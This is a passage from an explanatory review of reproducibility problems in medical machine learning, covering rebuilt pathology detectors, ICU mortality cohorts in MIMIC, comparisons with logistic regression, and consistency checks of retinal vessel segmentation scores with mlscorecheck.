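Kappa measures agreement with the correct answers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two kappas may not be directly comparable, because Lee and colleagues reported theirs on 500 slides of unclear origin, while the rebuild's comes from a validation set.

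Fell and colleagues' rebuilt version of Liu's system almost matched the published AUC on the validation slides, but its AUC dropped by 0.27 on the test slides. Their rebuilt version of the 2016 winner did no better than guessing on the test slides. If they had used only the validation slides, they could have reported both rebuilds as near-successes.

The papers described their networks fairly well and their data preparation poorly. Fell and colleagues had to guess at the following steps, among others:

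- **Dividing the slides.** The 2016 winner's paper did not explain how, or whether, the team had split its slides into training and validation sets. Lee's paper gave numbers of patches without stating whether the team had kept each patient's slides together.
- **Correcting the colours.** Laboratories stain tissue differently. Lee and colleagues had evened out the colours with a neural network but gave no details, so the rebuild left this step out.
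- **Cutting and labelling patches.** Two sources on the 2016 winner gave different patch sizes, 256 and 224 pixels. Neither that team nor Lee's stated how much of a patch had to be tumour for the patch to count as tumour.
- **Retraining on false alarms.** Both teams had added wrongly flagged patches to the training set and trained again. In the rebuild of Lee's system this produced 450,000 false alarms, ten times the number of normal patches in the original training set. The paper did not state how many to add, and Fell and colleagues chose 45,000.
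- **Building the heatmap.** Neither of these two papers made clear whether neighbouring patches overlapped.

Fell and colleagues call such seemingly minor details critical, but they did not vary them one at a time, and they acknowledge that the effect of any single omission is hard to separate from the rest. Their study therefore shows that the missing details mattered together, but not whether any one was decisive. They also observed that better-explained papers gave better results. This was true for judging whole slides, where Liu's system was the best described and its rebuild came closest to the original result on the test set, but not for locating individual tumours. On the competition's measure for that task, the rebuild of Liu's system scored 0.030, compared with 0.873 for the original, while the rebuild of the 2016 winner scored 0.371, compared with 0.693.

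Unlike in the eye study, these failures probably don't count against the original scores. The published results of the 2016 competition also list an AUC of 0.923 for the winner, and the 2017 rankings list a kappa of 0.957 for Lee's team. The fault therefore more likely lies in the descriptions or the rebuilds. Fell and colleagues deliberately made simple choices where a paper left out details. For example, they kept the default settings of the program that classified slides for the 2016 winner, although its documentation warns that these can lead to overfitting. A team seeking the best score would have searched for better settings. Fell and colleagues also cite a successful rebuild in this field, a 2021 study that found the results of one slide-analysis method broadly reproducible.

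### DiffusionQC against GrandQC

Unlike those two studies, a 2026 study re-ran a comparison between two methods. Both were programs that find artifacts, which are flaws from slide preparation and scanning, such as blurred areas, pen marks, folded tissue and air bubbles.

Weng, Seper and colleagues (2024), in *GrandQC*, trained a network on 420 slides in which people had marked the artifacts pixel by pixel. To avoid that labour, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionQC*, trained a diffusion model almost entirely on patches of clean tissue. A diffusion model is a network that learns to predict the noise added to an image. The program adds noise to a new patch, has the network predict it, and measures the error at each point. The error tends to be larger where the tissue looks unlike anything in the training set, so the program marks those places as artifacts. An enhanced version also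 uses 400 patches with artifacts and a contrastive term, an extra part of the training objective that pushes the network's representations of clean and flawed patches apart.

On 24 test slides, the enhanced version of DiffusionQC had an F1 score of 0.784 and GrandQC had 0.762. F1 combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged pixels that are artifact), and here it equals a Dice score calculated over all the slides together. Wang and colleagues claimed to outperform the state of the art but gave no confidence interval for the 0.022 margin. In their own table, GrandQC found more of the pen marks, folds and air bubbles, and DiffusionQC led only on blur. For air bubbles, GrandQC's sensitivity was 0.884 and DiffusionQC's was 0.026.

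Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, found no released code for DiffusionQC, so they rebuilt it. The DiffusionQC paper gives the number of training slides as 24, 16 and 14 in different places, and they used 16. Where the method was ambiguous, they trained each plausible version, five in all. They did not need to rebuild GrandQC because its developers had published its output for most of these slides.

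GrandQC scored 0.755, close to the published 0.762, which suggests that the new scoring procedure was sound. The best rebuilt version of DiffusionQC scored 0.688, and retraining it from a different random start gave 0.692, so GrandQC was now ahead.

### A reversed order and an unresolved one

Moutselos and Maglogiannis then asked whether GrandQC's lead would persist on other slides. They used the bootstrap, a method that imitates drawing new test sets. A computer draws slides at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the two methods. They did this 20,000 times, always using the same drawn slides for both methods. The observed difference was 0.062 in GrandQC's favour, with a 95% interval from −0.068 to +0.213. (The two scores differ by 0.067, apparently because GrandQC's output was available for only 21 of the 24 slides.)

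The order reversed when one particular rebuild scored below GrandQC on one set of slides. The interval leaves open whether GrandQC would be better on untested slides, since it could be ahead by 0.21 or behind by 0.07. The re-run therefore neither shows that GrandQC is the better method nor refutes the original ranking, but it undermines the evidence for that ranking. If the original comparison was about as uncertain, a lead of 0.022 is almost no evidence that one method is better. The exact uncertainty is unknown because Wang and colleagues did not publish their results for each slide.

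The interval is so wide because a few slides dominate the score. Only 13 of the 24 contain artifacts, and four of these hold 70% of the artifact pixels that counted. Moutselos and Maglogiannis expressed this as an effective sample size. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the numbers of artifact pixels in each slide, then:

effective sample size = (w₁ + w₂ + …)² / (w₁² + w₂² + …)

The actual slides gave 6.2, whereas thirteen slides with equal amounts would give 13. The two methods also did well on different slides, with GrandQC ahead by 0.38 on one and behind by 0.24 on another.

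Moutselos and Maglogiannis attribute the drop in DiffusionQC's own score, from 0.784 to 0.688, to differences in implementation. They argue that the choice of slides cannot explain it because both teams used the same 24. That is right if the slides were the same, but the DiffusionQC paper does not list its test slides, and Moutselos and Maglogiannis mention deliberately placing two slides from its figures in their test set. If the other slides differ, chance could account for part of the drop. GrandQC's nearly unchanged score is some evidence against this.

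One scoring decision affected the results as much as the choice of method. GrandQC has a category for dark spots and foreign objects, which the reference annotations lack. GrandQC scores 0.755 if pixels in this category count as artifact and 0.691 if they don't, which is practically level with the rebuilt DiffusionQC. The difference of 0.064 is almost three times the margin in the original paper.

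The scores for blur explain most of this. GrandQC's sensitivity to blur falls from 0.963 to 0.724 when its dark-spot labels are not counted, so it had evidently labelled many blurred areas as dark spots. Moutselos and Maglogiannis preferred to count those labels, because the task was only to separate artifact from clean tissue and DiffusionQC does not name artifact types. That seems reasonable, but the choice would have decided the result, so they reported both figures.

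The rebuild also needed a rule for ignoring the bare glass around the tissue. The DiffusionQC paper does not provide one, so Moutselos and Maglogiannis used colour and brightness. Blur makes tissue paler, so their rule discarded 41.4% of the annotated blurred area but only 2.6% of the air bubbles. The rebuilt detector found 89.2% of the remaining blur. Counting the discarded blur as missed would lower that to 52.7%.

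One part of the original paper did hold up. The contrastive term raised the rebuilt detector's F1 from 0.673 to 0.688, with an interval for the gain of 0.004 to 0.034, and a second training run gave a similar gain. Even this small test set could distinguish the two versions because they tend to succeed and fail on the same slides. Wang and colleagues had introduced the term to help with folds and air bubbles, but the clear benefit was for pen marks.

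### Faults in the rebuild itself

Moutselos and Maglogiannis later found problems in their own version, with opposite effects on its score. They had chosen its thresholds by trying 25 combinations on the test slides and keeping the best. In a follow-up, *Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning* (2026), they scored each slide with thresholds chosen on the other slides. This lowered the basic detector's score from 0.673 to 0.657, a difference of 0.016, which is most of the margin by which DiffusionQC had originally beaten GrandQC. The DiffusionQC paper also describes tuning two threshold limits but doesn't state on which slides.

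The second problem made the rebuild look worse. The original team trained on 63,000 clean patches, but the rebuild extracted only 2,185 from its 16 slides because the paper did not specify how to select them. Moutselos and Maglogiannis report in *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (2026) that their selection also excluded much normal tissue with large clear spaces, such as fat and lung. With few examples of such tissue in its training data, the detector flagged it as an artifact.

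Moutselos and Maglogiannis replaced the colour-based selection with a texture-based one and retrained a newer version of the detector. On four clean slides kept out of training, the share of tissue it wrongly flagged fell from 10.2% to 1.6%. A random subset of the new training set, no larger than the old one, worked equally well, so the improvement came from the kind of tissue and not the amount. On images from other hospitals, the reduction was only about a fifth, and the evidence for it was inconclusive. They did not repeat the comparison with GrandQC, so nobody knows how much the correction would raise the score of 0.688.

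### The dispute over Google's breast screening system

All three rebuilding teams had at least a usable description and public images. Critics of Google's breast screening system, which McKinney and colleagues introduced in *Nature* in January 2020, argued that outsiders had too little to work with. McKinney and colleagues claimed that the system could outperform radiologists in both robustness and speed, according to *Scientists voice concerns call for transparency and reproducibility in AI research*, an article from the Toronto hospital network UHN.

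That October, *Nature* published *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, in which Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) objected that the lack of code and methodological detail undermined the study's scientific value. McKinney and colleagues replied in the same journal that researchers could apply for access to the study's largest dataset.

Another team that has the data can test its own rebuild on the same patients, but the Camelyon study shows how far a rebuild can still fall short. Readers can use the code to find details that papers omit, but they cannot recalculate the printed scores without the patients' images. For a hospital that wants to know how the system performs on its own patients, the trained network would be more useful than the data or the code.

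More studies by the developers can provide evidence about new patients, but they don't enable outsiders to check the 2020 result. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, report on past and newly collected cases from several centres. Google researchers took part alongside British hospitals and universities.

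### What a failed rebuild proves

A rebuilt system can fall short of the published score because the original score was overstated, the paper's description was incomplete, or the copy was poor. If the data also differ, the published score could be entirely correct and the original system could still perform worse on the new patients.

A failure to reproduce a published score is stronger evidence against it when competent teams can usually reproduce sound scores. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that a score is sound, and assume for simplicity that nobody could reproduce an unsound one. If competent teams reproduce nine sound scores out of ten, a failure should lower the reader's confidence to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.20), or about 29%. If they reproduce only one in ten, confidence should fall only to 0.72/(0.72 + 0.20), or about 78%. For papers as incomplete as those on the Camelyon systems, the lower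 success rate seems more realistic.

A team that fails to reproduce a result can learn more about why by checking parts of its work against known results. Moutselos and Maglogiannis scored GrandQC's published output and came within 0.007 of the original figure, which made a scoring error unlikely and left the rebuilt detector as the main suspected cause. Voets and colleagues learned something similar by retraining with the published settings. Changing one uncertain step at a time reveals even more, and Moutselos and Maglogiannis used this method to trace their false alarms to the choice of training tissue.

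Failed rebuilds can also lead to false claims of superiority when authors use them as baselines. Suppose a new eye detector had an AUC of 0.92 on Messidor-2. It would beat the rebuild by Voets and colleagues by 0.067, a large margin in this field, but fall 0.07 below the score that Gulshan and colleagues reported. Authors who rebuild a baseline should therefore print the original score beside the rebuild's score, to show how much of the margin might come from the rebuilding.

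## Predicting death in intensive care: one database, different patients

Voets and colleagues could not obtain the photographs that Google's eye-disease detector was trained on. Researchers who predict deaths in intensive care rarely have this problem, because many use the same public database, MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care). It holds patient records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, including vital signs, laboratory results and clinical notes. MIMIC-II covers 2001 to 2008, MIMIC-III extends it to 2012 and has over 50,000 admissions, and MIMIC-IV includes patients from as late as 2022.

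A mortality model estimates each patient's risk of dying, usually from data collected early in the stay, and most papers report its AUC. Even when papers use the same database, their AUCs are often not comparable, because each team selects its own patients.

### Building a patient group

In *Reproducibility in critical care*, Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017) rebuilt the patient groups of earlier MIMIC studies and ran the same two simple models, logistic regression and gradient boosting, on each. Logistic regression multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Gradient boosting builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Because the models stayed the same, differences in their scores show how much the choice of patients matters.

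MIMIC-III contains 61,532 intensive care stays. Johnson and colleagues removed patients under 15, stays without valid data, stays of less than four hours and the accounts of organ donors, which left 52,085. A researcher must then decide which deaths count:

| Deaths counted | Number | Share of stays |
|---|---|---|
| Within 48 hours of entering intensive care | 1,614 | 3.1% |
| In intensive care | 4,185 | 8.0% |
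| In hospital | 6,192 | 11.9% |
| In hospital or within 30 days of leaving it | 8,633 | 16.6% |
| In hospital or within a year of leaving it | 15,052 | 28.9% |

Later deaths are harder to predict. In one rebuilt group of 28,172 stays, gradient boosting on the first 12 hours of data had an AUC of 0.885 for death in hospital, 0.869 for death by 30 days after discharge, and 0.845 for death within a year.

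Restricting a study to older patients changes both the death rate and how hard death is to predict. Of all patients who left hospital alive, 5.3% died within 30 days, compared with 7.7% of those aged 65 or over. The restriction also removes many young patients whom a model could easily classify as low-risk.

Some studies include only each patient's first stay. In a group of about 23,400 stays, this removes about 1,700 and lowers the hospital death rate from about 12.9% to 12.3%. Studies that include repeat stays risk leakage between training and test data. Johnson and colleagues prevented this by keeping all of a patient's stays in the same cross-validation fold.

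Raising the minimum length of stay from 12 to 24 hours in the group of 28,172 removes 4,730 stays and increases the hospital death rate from 12.2% to 12.9%.

The effect of patient selection also depends on how many hours of data the model receives. In another group of patients, gradient boosting's AUC rose from 0.906 with 24 hours of data to 0.931 with 72 hours. Part of that gain is probably artificial. The group had no minimum stay, so for a patient who died on the second day, the 72-hour window included the last hours of life. In the original study, the AUC fell instead, from 0.866 to 0.739. If that study excluded patients who died within the window but didn't report doing so, that could explain the difference.

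Two of the studies used five hours of data starting 17 hours before the patient died or left intensive care. A hospital could not use a model this way, because nobody knows in advance when either will happen.

### Twenty-eight publications

Johnson and colleagues found 328 studies that used MIMIC. Of these, 27 developed a mortality model, and they added nine more from reference lists. They then excluded eight that used bedside waveforms, did not report an AUC, or had selection rules too complex to reproduce. The remaining 28 publications described 38 experiments. Only three of the 28 had released their code.

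In half of the experiments, the rebuilt group was at least 25% larger or smaller than the reported one. The largest discrepancy was 11,767 patients, in a study that had reported 10,202. Seven counts matched exactly, but only because the rebuilding code stopped once it had as many stays as the paper reported.

A rebuilt patient group can be close to the original in size but may not contain the same patients. Johnson and colleagues describe their reconstruction of a group from a 2009 study as among their most faithful, and credit the detailed account in a PhD thesis. The rebuilt group had 10,696 patients and the original had 10,066, but their death rates were 6.3% and 17.0%. For a sepsis study, the counts were 2,251 and 2,002, but the death rates were 39.6% and 21.1%.

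The two simple models scored surprisingly well. In the 22 experiments on death in hospital, logistic regression matched or beat the best published score 64% of the time, and gradient boosting did so 82% of the time. Across all 38 experiments, the scores in the paper give 71% and 84%. Johnson and colleagues had not tuned either model, but they had used clinical knowledge to choose the measurements, such as the highest, lowest, first and last heart rate. They think this often-neglected step explains much of the result.

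### One experiment in numbers

Differences between the patient groups can also produce such results. Grnarova and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on clinical notes to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital. They reported an AUC of 0.858 on a group of 31,244 patients with a death rate of 3.70%. The rebuilt group had 29,572 stays and a death rate of 16.36%. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.953 on this group, so it appeared to outperform the network by 0.095.

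Johnson and colleagues suspected that studies like this one had excluded patients who died in hospital, and the death rates support this. In the rebuilt group, 4,839 patients had died by 30 days after discharge, 3,695 of them in hospital. The other 1,144 make up 3.9% of the group, close to the reported 3.70%. Leaving out hospital deaths from the one-year figure gives 12.1%, close to the 12.06% that Grnarova and colleagues reported, so they had evidently counted only deaths after discharge.

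Deaths in hospital are much easier to predict here, because the data run to the end of the intensive care stay and can include a dying patient's final hours. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.977 for them. When a group contains two kinds of death, the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for each kind, weighted by the number of deaths. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.98 for deaths in hospital and only 0.858, the network's published score, for deaths after discharge:

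(3,695/4,839) × 0.98 + (1,144/4,839) × 0.858 ≈ 0.951

This is almost the same as logistic regression's score. The regression's whole lead over the network could therefore come from deaths that were easier to predict, so the comparison is no evidence that it predicts better.

The fairest comparisons are probably the four experiments on 4,000 patients from a 2012 public competition, because the death rate in the rebuilt group (14.35%) was close to the reported one (13.85%). The published AUCs were 0.818, 0.842, 0.846 and 0.860. Logistic regression scored 0.827 and beat only the lowest. Gradient boosting scored 0.846 and beat three, two of them by less than 0.004. On similar patients, the simple models were competitive with the published ones but not clearly better.

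Johnson and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the original authors were trying to summarise patients' conditions in a useful way, and predicted death only to check the summary. These authors may not have tried to get the highest possible score.

### Is machine learning better than logistic regression?

A fair test would run both kinds of model on the same patients within one study. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) collected such tests from across medicine in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression*. (This is separate from the 2025 study of conference papers.) They found 71 studies published between January 2016 and August 2017, with a median of 1,250 patients and 19 predictors, and extracted 282 comparisons of AUC from 58 of them.

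They then checked each comparison for five signs of bias:

- The validation was biased or poorly explained.
- Only one side had its variables selected from the data beforehand.
- The two sides treated continuous measurements, such as age, differently.
- The two sides received different predictors.
- Only one side had a correction for a rare outcome.

A comparison counted as low-risk only if it was clearly free of all five. Because an AUC cannot exceed 1, the review measured differences in logit(AUC), the natural logarithm of AUC/(1 − AUC). The table also converts each result into the AUC that machine learning would have if logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80.

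| Comparisons | Machine learning's lead in logit(AUC) | 95% interval | Equivalent AUC against 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 at low risk of bias | 0.00 | −0.18 to 0.18 | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.83) |
| 137 at high risk of bias | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.47 | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.86) |

Machine learning thus appeared better only in the comparisons with possible flaws, probably because a flexible method gains more from leakage than logistic regression does. But this pattern does not prove that bias caused the difference, because the two sets of comparisons also involved different diseases, patients and methods. Validation was unclear or potentially biased in 68% of the studies. The interval for the low-risk comparisons also allows an average gain of 0.03, which is larger than many of the margins that papers present as progress.

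Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, object that the review compared only AUCs. A model can rank patients well and still overestimate every patient's risk by a factor of two. The review could hardly have avoided this limitation, since 79% of the studies did not report whether the predicted risks were accurate. Hu and colleagues also point out that it did not investigate whether factors such as sample size or tuning caused the differences. The review also lists this as a limitation, and recommends testing different scenarios on the same datasets.

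The review also contains little deep learning. Of the 26 studies with neural networks, 22 used a single hidden layer and only three used more. It excluded image-based predictions and papers that introduced a new modelling method, the usual source of outperformance claims. Its result is a good reason to include logistic regression as a baseline, but it does not show whether a particular new network is better.

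Hu and colleagues conclude that no method is best for all clinical data. They argue that typical clinical tables favour logistic regression because they are small and noisy and have few predictors. Supporters of machine learning expect it to perform better when there are many predictors. The 2019 review included only 23 comparisons with more than 100 predictors, all at high risk of bias, and the median difference in AUC was −0.005.

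### Google's baseline with 28 measurements

In a Google study, *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) tested the case for many predictors on a far larger scale. They used 216,221 hospitalisations at two US medical centres, including stays outside intensive care. The input to their networks was each patient's entire record, which at admission contained an average of 137,882 pieces of data. The researchers claimed that their networks outperformed traditional, clinically used models "in all cases".

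Twenty-four hours after admission, the deep model predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.95 at Hospital A and 0.93 at Hospital B, compared with 0.85 and 0.86 for the baseline. The baseline was a logistic regression that used four vital signs and 24 common laboratory tests. Rajkomar and colleagues based it on an existing warning score, added variables to make it more accurate, and ran it on the same patients as the deep model, so it is a reasonable stand-in for what hospitals were using.

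This comparison is a poor test of deep learning as a method because the two models differed in their data as well as their design. The 0.10 margin at Hospital A could come from the network, the thousands of extra pieces of data, or both. The paper's supplement described stronger baselines, but the main text reported only the clinical ones.

After a critic questioned the use of AUC, Rajkomar, Dai and colleagues (2018) published a *Reply* with scores for their "full feature, enhanced baseline". They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of flagged patients have the outcome as the model flags more patients. Random guessing scores about the same as the outcome's frequency, which is 0.02 for death.

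| Outcome | Hospital | Clinical baseline | Enhanced baseline | Deep model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | A | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Death in hospital | B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Unplanned readmission | A | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Unplanned readmission | B | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Stay of a week or more | A | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Stay of a week or more | B | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The deep model still came first every time against the enhanced baseline, but its lead shrank by about four-fifths on long stays and almost two-thirds on readmission. For death, it shrank by about half at Hospital A and a quarter at Hospital B. The evidence for the deep model is strongest for deaths at Hospital B, where its 95% interval (0.37 to 0.48) lies above the baseline's (0.25 to 0.35). At Hospital A the intervals overlap, and the test set included only 170 deaths.

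Google Research's blog post *Deep Learning for Electronic Health Records* publicized the study using the weaker comparison. It reported an AUC of 0.86 for predicting long stays, against 0.76 for "traditional logistic regression". The enhanced baseline removed a larger share of the deep model's lead for long stays than for any other outcome.

### Shared code and benchmarks

Patient selection is easier to repeat when researchers share the code for it. *The MIMIC Code Repository* (Johnson, Stone and colleagues, 2017) presented a public collection of code for working with the database. It includes code for standard severity scores, so teams do not each have to write their own.

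A benchmark goes further by defining the whole task. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2017) released code that turns MIMIC-III into set training and test data for four tasks, including predicting death in hospital from the first 48 hours. Johnson, Pollard and Mark included this study among the 28 whose patient groups they tried to rebuild from the text. The published AUC was 0.863, and logistic regression scored 0.929 on the rebuilt group. But the rebuilt group included patients who had died within the first 48 hours, because it kept the stays shorter than 48 hours that the benchmark leaves out. Running the benchmark's code avoids this mismatch.

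In 2023, van de Water and colleagues introduced Yet Another ICU Benchmark (YAIB), which covers several intensive care databases and lets researchers define their own patient groups in shareable code. They found that the choice of database, patients and preprocessing often affected performance more than the type of model did. Using the same patients is still not enough for a fair comparison, because teams can score the same test set in different ways.

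Many studies still define their own prediction tasks. The review *Early Prediction of In-Hospital ICU Mortality Using Innovative First-Day Data* (2025) lists one study in which a neural network predicted death within 28 days among patients with heart failure and high blood pressure, with an AUC of 0.764. In another study in the same table, gradient boosting predicted death within three days among 27,550 adults, with an AUC of 0.882. Because the patients and time windows differ, these AUCs don't show which method is better.

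### Deep and simple models on the same data

When researchers have tested deep learning and simpler models on the same data, the advantage of deep learning has often been small. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025) cites a 2020 analysis by Bellamy and colleagues, who found that deep recurrent networks, which read measurements in time order, were only slightly better than logistic regression on MIMIC tasks.

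Gradient boosting is a strong baseline even with little tuning. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) tests a network that represents an intensive care stay as a graph of connected events. All its baselines used the same stays, data splits and hours of data. On MIMIC-IV, gradient boosting with fixed settings had an AUC of about 0.91 for patients from 2017 to 2019 and 0.90 for those from 2020 to 2022. Choosing the settings on validation data changed these figures by no more than 0.002, so poor tuning of this baseline could hardly explain a new model's lead over it.

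The same paper also tested its models on eICU, a separate intensive care database, where it added an established clinical score as a benchmark. It discloses that this score used diagnoses and other illnesses that the other models did not receive, and was available for only 88.1% of stays. Readers can therefore allow for the mismatch, which here favours the clinical score.

*Predicting ICU In-Hospital Mortality Using Adaptive Transformer Layer Fusion* (2025), which introduces another new network, also trained its own baselines, using AutoGluon to run a wide range of models from nearest-neighbour methods to boosting and other networks. All its scripts used the same random seed, 42, so the results do not show how much they vary between training runs.

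A much larger gap appears in *SurvBench* (2025), a shared pipeline for survival analysis, which predicts when an event will happen as well as whether it will. It scores models by concordance, roughly the chance that, of two patients, the one who died sooner had the higher predicted risk. On MIMIC-IV, the Cox model, a standard statistical method from 1972, scored 0.683. The neural network DeepHit scored 0.692, and a later version, Dynamic-DeepHit, scored 0.842. The networks' scores are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations of 0.003 and 0.010, so random variation between runs cannot explain Dynamic-DeepHit's lead of 0.15 over DeepHit.

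Differences in the input might explain Dynamic-DeepHit's lead. It reads a series of measurements over time, whereas the Cox model and DeepHit take one fixed list of values for each patient. How much of the lead is due to the network therefore depends on how well that list summarises the series. The lead over the Cox model was also much smaller for later deaths. At 24 hours, Dynamic-DeepHit's AUC was 0.887 and the Cox model's was 0.653. At one week, they were 0.732 and 0.671. The two models' integrated Brier scores, which measure the error in the predicted probabilities, were almost equal, at 0.071 and 0.072.

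## Retinal vessels: one test set scored in two ways

Intensive care researchers who share a database can still study different patients. DRIVE, a public collection of eye photographs, seems to prevent this because it comes divided into 20 training images and 20 test images. People traced the blood vessels in these photographs by hand, and a program has to label every pixel as vessel or background. Over about 15 years, researchers published hundreds of algorithms for this task. Most papers ranked them by accuracy, sensitivity (the share of vessel pixels the program finds) and specificity (the share of background pixels it leaves unmarked).

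Kovács and Fazekas (2022), in *A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation*, found that most of these rankings used scores that were not comparable. Each photograph shows a disc of retina on a black rectangle. Some authors scored only the pixels inside the disc, others scored every pixel, and most did not state which.

### What the black border adds

The border makes up about 31% of the pixels, and almost any program can label it correctly. If a program makes no mistakes there, all its errors lie in the remaining 69%, so:

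error over all pixels = 0.69 × error inside the disc

A second person also traced the vessels in the test images, and comparing the two tracings gives a human benchmark. The second annotator's accuracy is 0.9473 inside the disc and 0.9636 over all pixels. The tracing is the same in both cases, so the gain of 0.0163 comes entirely from counting the pixels outside the disc, and it is much larger than the gains of 0.001 that papers in this field claim as progress.

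An effect of this size can easily reverse a ranking. Suppose method X has an accuracy of 0.955 inside the disc and method Y has 0.965 over all pixels. Y appears to lead by 0.010 in a table that lists both numbers. But Y's error inside the disc is 0.035/0.69 = 0.051, so its accuracy there is only 0.949, and X is ahead by 0.006.

The border also raises specificity, but it hardly affects sensitivity because it contains almost no vessel pixels. The Dice score is similarly stable because it doesn't count correctly labelled background. *MDFI-Net* (2024), which introduces a new network for this task, reports its DRIVE scores both ways. Its accuracy is 0.9652 inside the disc and 0.9791 over all pixels, while its F1 score, which is the same as Dice here, is 0.8379 both times.

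### Finding the region from three scores

Kovács and Fazekas worked out which region a paper had used without its code or its output images. Their method relies on the fact that accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the number of pixels of each kind. With p vessel pixels and n other pixels:

accuracy = (sensitivity × p + specificity × n)/(p + n)

Anyone can count the vessel pixels (p) and background pixels (n) in the public annotations, both within the disc and across the whole rectangle. With these counts, a paper's sensitivity and specificity imply a different accuracy for each region. Comparing both values with the reported accuracy shows which region fits the paper's scores.

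In one of their examples, the accuracy on a single image is 0.9492, the sensitivity is 0.7965 and the specificity is 0.9722.

| Region | Vessel pixels | Other pixels | Accuracy implied by the other two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc only | 29,412 | 194,965 | 0.9492 |
| All pixels | 29,440 | 300,520 | 0.9565 |

The scores are consistent with evaluation inside the disc. Rounding cannot reconcile them with the other explanation, because a score printed to four decimals is within 0.00005 of its unrounded value, and errors of that size in sensitivity and specificity can shift the implied accuracy by at most 0.00005. The gap between 0.9565 and 0.9492 is more than a hundred times larger.

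The same formula can be rearranged to give the share of scored pixels that are vessel:

vessel share = (specificity − accuracy)/(specificity − sensitivity)

For the example this is 0.0230/0.1757, or 13.1%. Vessels fill 13.1% of the disc in this image but only 8.9% of the rectangle.

The full test is stricter because pixel counts must be whole numbers. It searches for counts of correctly labelled vessel and non-vessel pixels that together produce all the printed scores. If no such counts exist, the scores cannot have come from the assumed test set.

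This requirement adds little on an image with hundreds of thousands of pixels but is powerful on small test sets. Kovács and Fazekas (2023), in *mlscorecheck*, give an example with 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases. A classifier that correctly labels 81 positives and 850 negatives has a sensitivity of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.8464. If a paper misprinted the accuracy as 0.8474, the classifier would have needed about 851.1 correct negatives, which is impossible.

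### Rounding and averaging

The test is weaker when authors report fewer decimals. Rounded to two places, the scores in the DRIVE example become 0.95, 0.80 and 0.97. The vessel share could then be anything from about 6% to 18%, a range that includes the values for both the disc and the whole rectangle. Three decimals would still distinguish the two regions.

Most papers report only averages over the 20 test images, and there are two ways to calculate them. Researchers can pool the pixels of all the images and calculate each score once, or calculate the scores for each image and average those. The results are usually similar but not identical. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) compares the two methods on a hypothetical five-fold cross-validation. Sensitivity is 0.7391 with one method and 0.7390 with the other,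 while precision is 0.7606 and 0.7465.

A test that works to the fourth decimal has to allow for such differences. If authors pooled the pixels, the test works as it does for a single image, using the total counts. If they averaged the images' scores, each of the 20 images has two unknown counts, and the 40 unknowns have far too many combinations to try one by one. Fazekas and Kovács use integer linear programming, a standard technique for deciding whether any whole numbers can satisfy a list of linear conditions. If a paper doesn't state which method was used, they run both tests and reject a region only if the scores fail both.

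### One hundred papers

Kovács and Fazekas applied the test to 100 of the most cited papers with DRIVE results. In their later summary, about 30% of the papers had scores that fitted neither the disc nor all pixels, and the rest had scores that fitted only one of the two. They also counted 91 rankings that mixed scores from different regions. In these rankings, methods scored on all pixels consistently looked better than they were.

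They then converted the all-pixel scores into disc scores and ranked the methods again. The highest corrected accuracy was 0.9582, although some published figures were much higher. In an uncorrected table, the second annotator's all-pixel score of 0.9636 would rank above the best algorithm, even though the algorithm scores 0.0109 higher when both are measured inside the disc.

That lead does not prove that the algorithm finds vessels better than a person. Accuracy here measures agreement with the first annotator, and a program may learn an annotator's habits from the training images, such as how wide to draw a vessel or where to stop following a faint one. A second person has no reason to share those habits. Even with the region corrected, the ranking rests on 20 photographs, which are too few to make a gain of 0.001 convincing.

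The papers whose scores fitted neither region are harder to interpret. Possible causes include typing errors, a custom outline of the disc, omitted images and unusual definitions of the scores. A misfit shows that the printed scores are inconsistent with the assumed evaluation, but it doesn't show which of the two is wrong, or that the true score would be lower.

### What a passed test leaves open

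The test relies on arithmetic, not probability, so it produces no false alarms as long as its inputs are right. It can, however, miss errors. According to the documentation of mlscorecheck, the software that runs the test, passing shows that the authors could have followed the presumed protocol but does not guarantee that they did.

Passing the test also doesn't show how the authors obtained their model. If a team tuned its network on the 20 test images, its accuracy, sensitivity and specificity would be inflated but still consistent with each other. Scores from a baseline that the authors ran with poor settings would also be consistent. Even scores calculated from invented but plausible pixel counts would pass.

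The test's detection rate depends on the kind of error and the number of decimals in the reported scores. In the journal version of their paper, Fazekas and Kovács (2024) simulated one kind of leakage in data on preterm birth. The test detected it 71% of the time with scores reported to four decimals, and less often with fewer.

### A general tool and a check of skin cancer papers

The package mlscorecheck is free and extends the method well beyond retinal images. A user enters the printed scores, their rounding and a description of the test set, and the program reports whether those scores could occur together. It supports 20 scores for a single test set or pooled results. For averages of separate scores, it supports only accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy, because the other scores do not produce linear conditions. It cannot test an AUC, which does not come from a single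 set of correct and incorrect labels.

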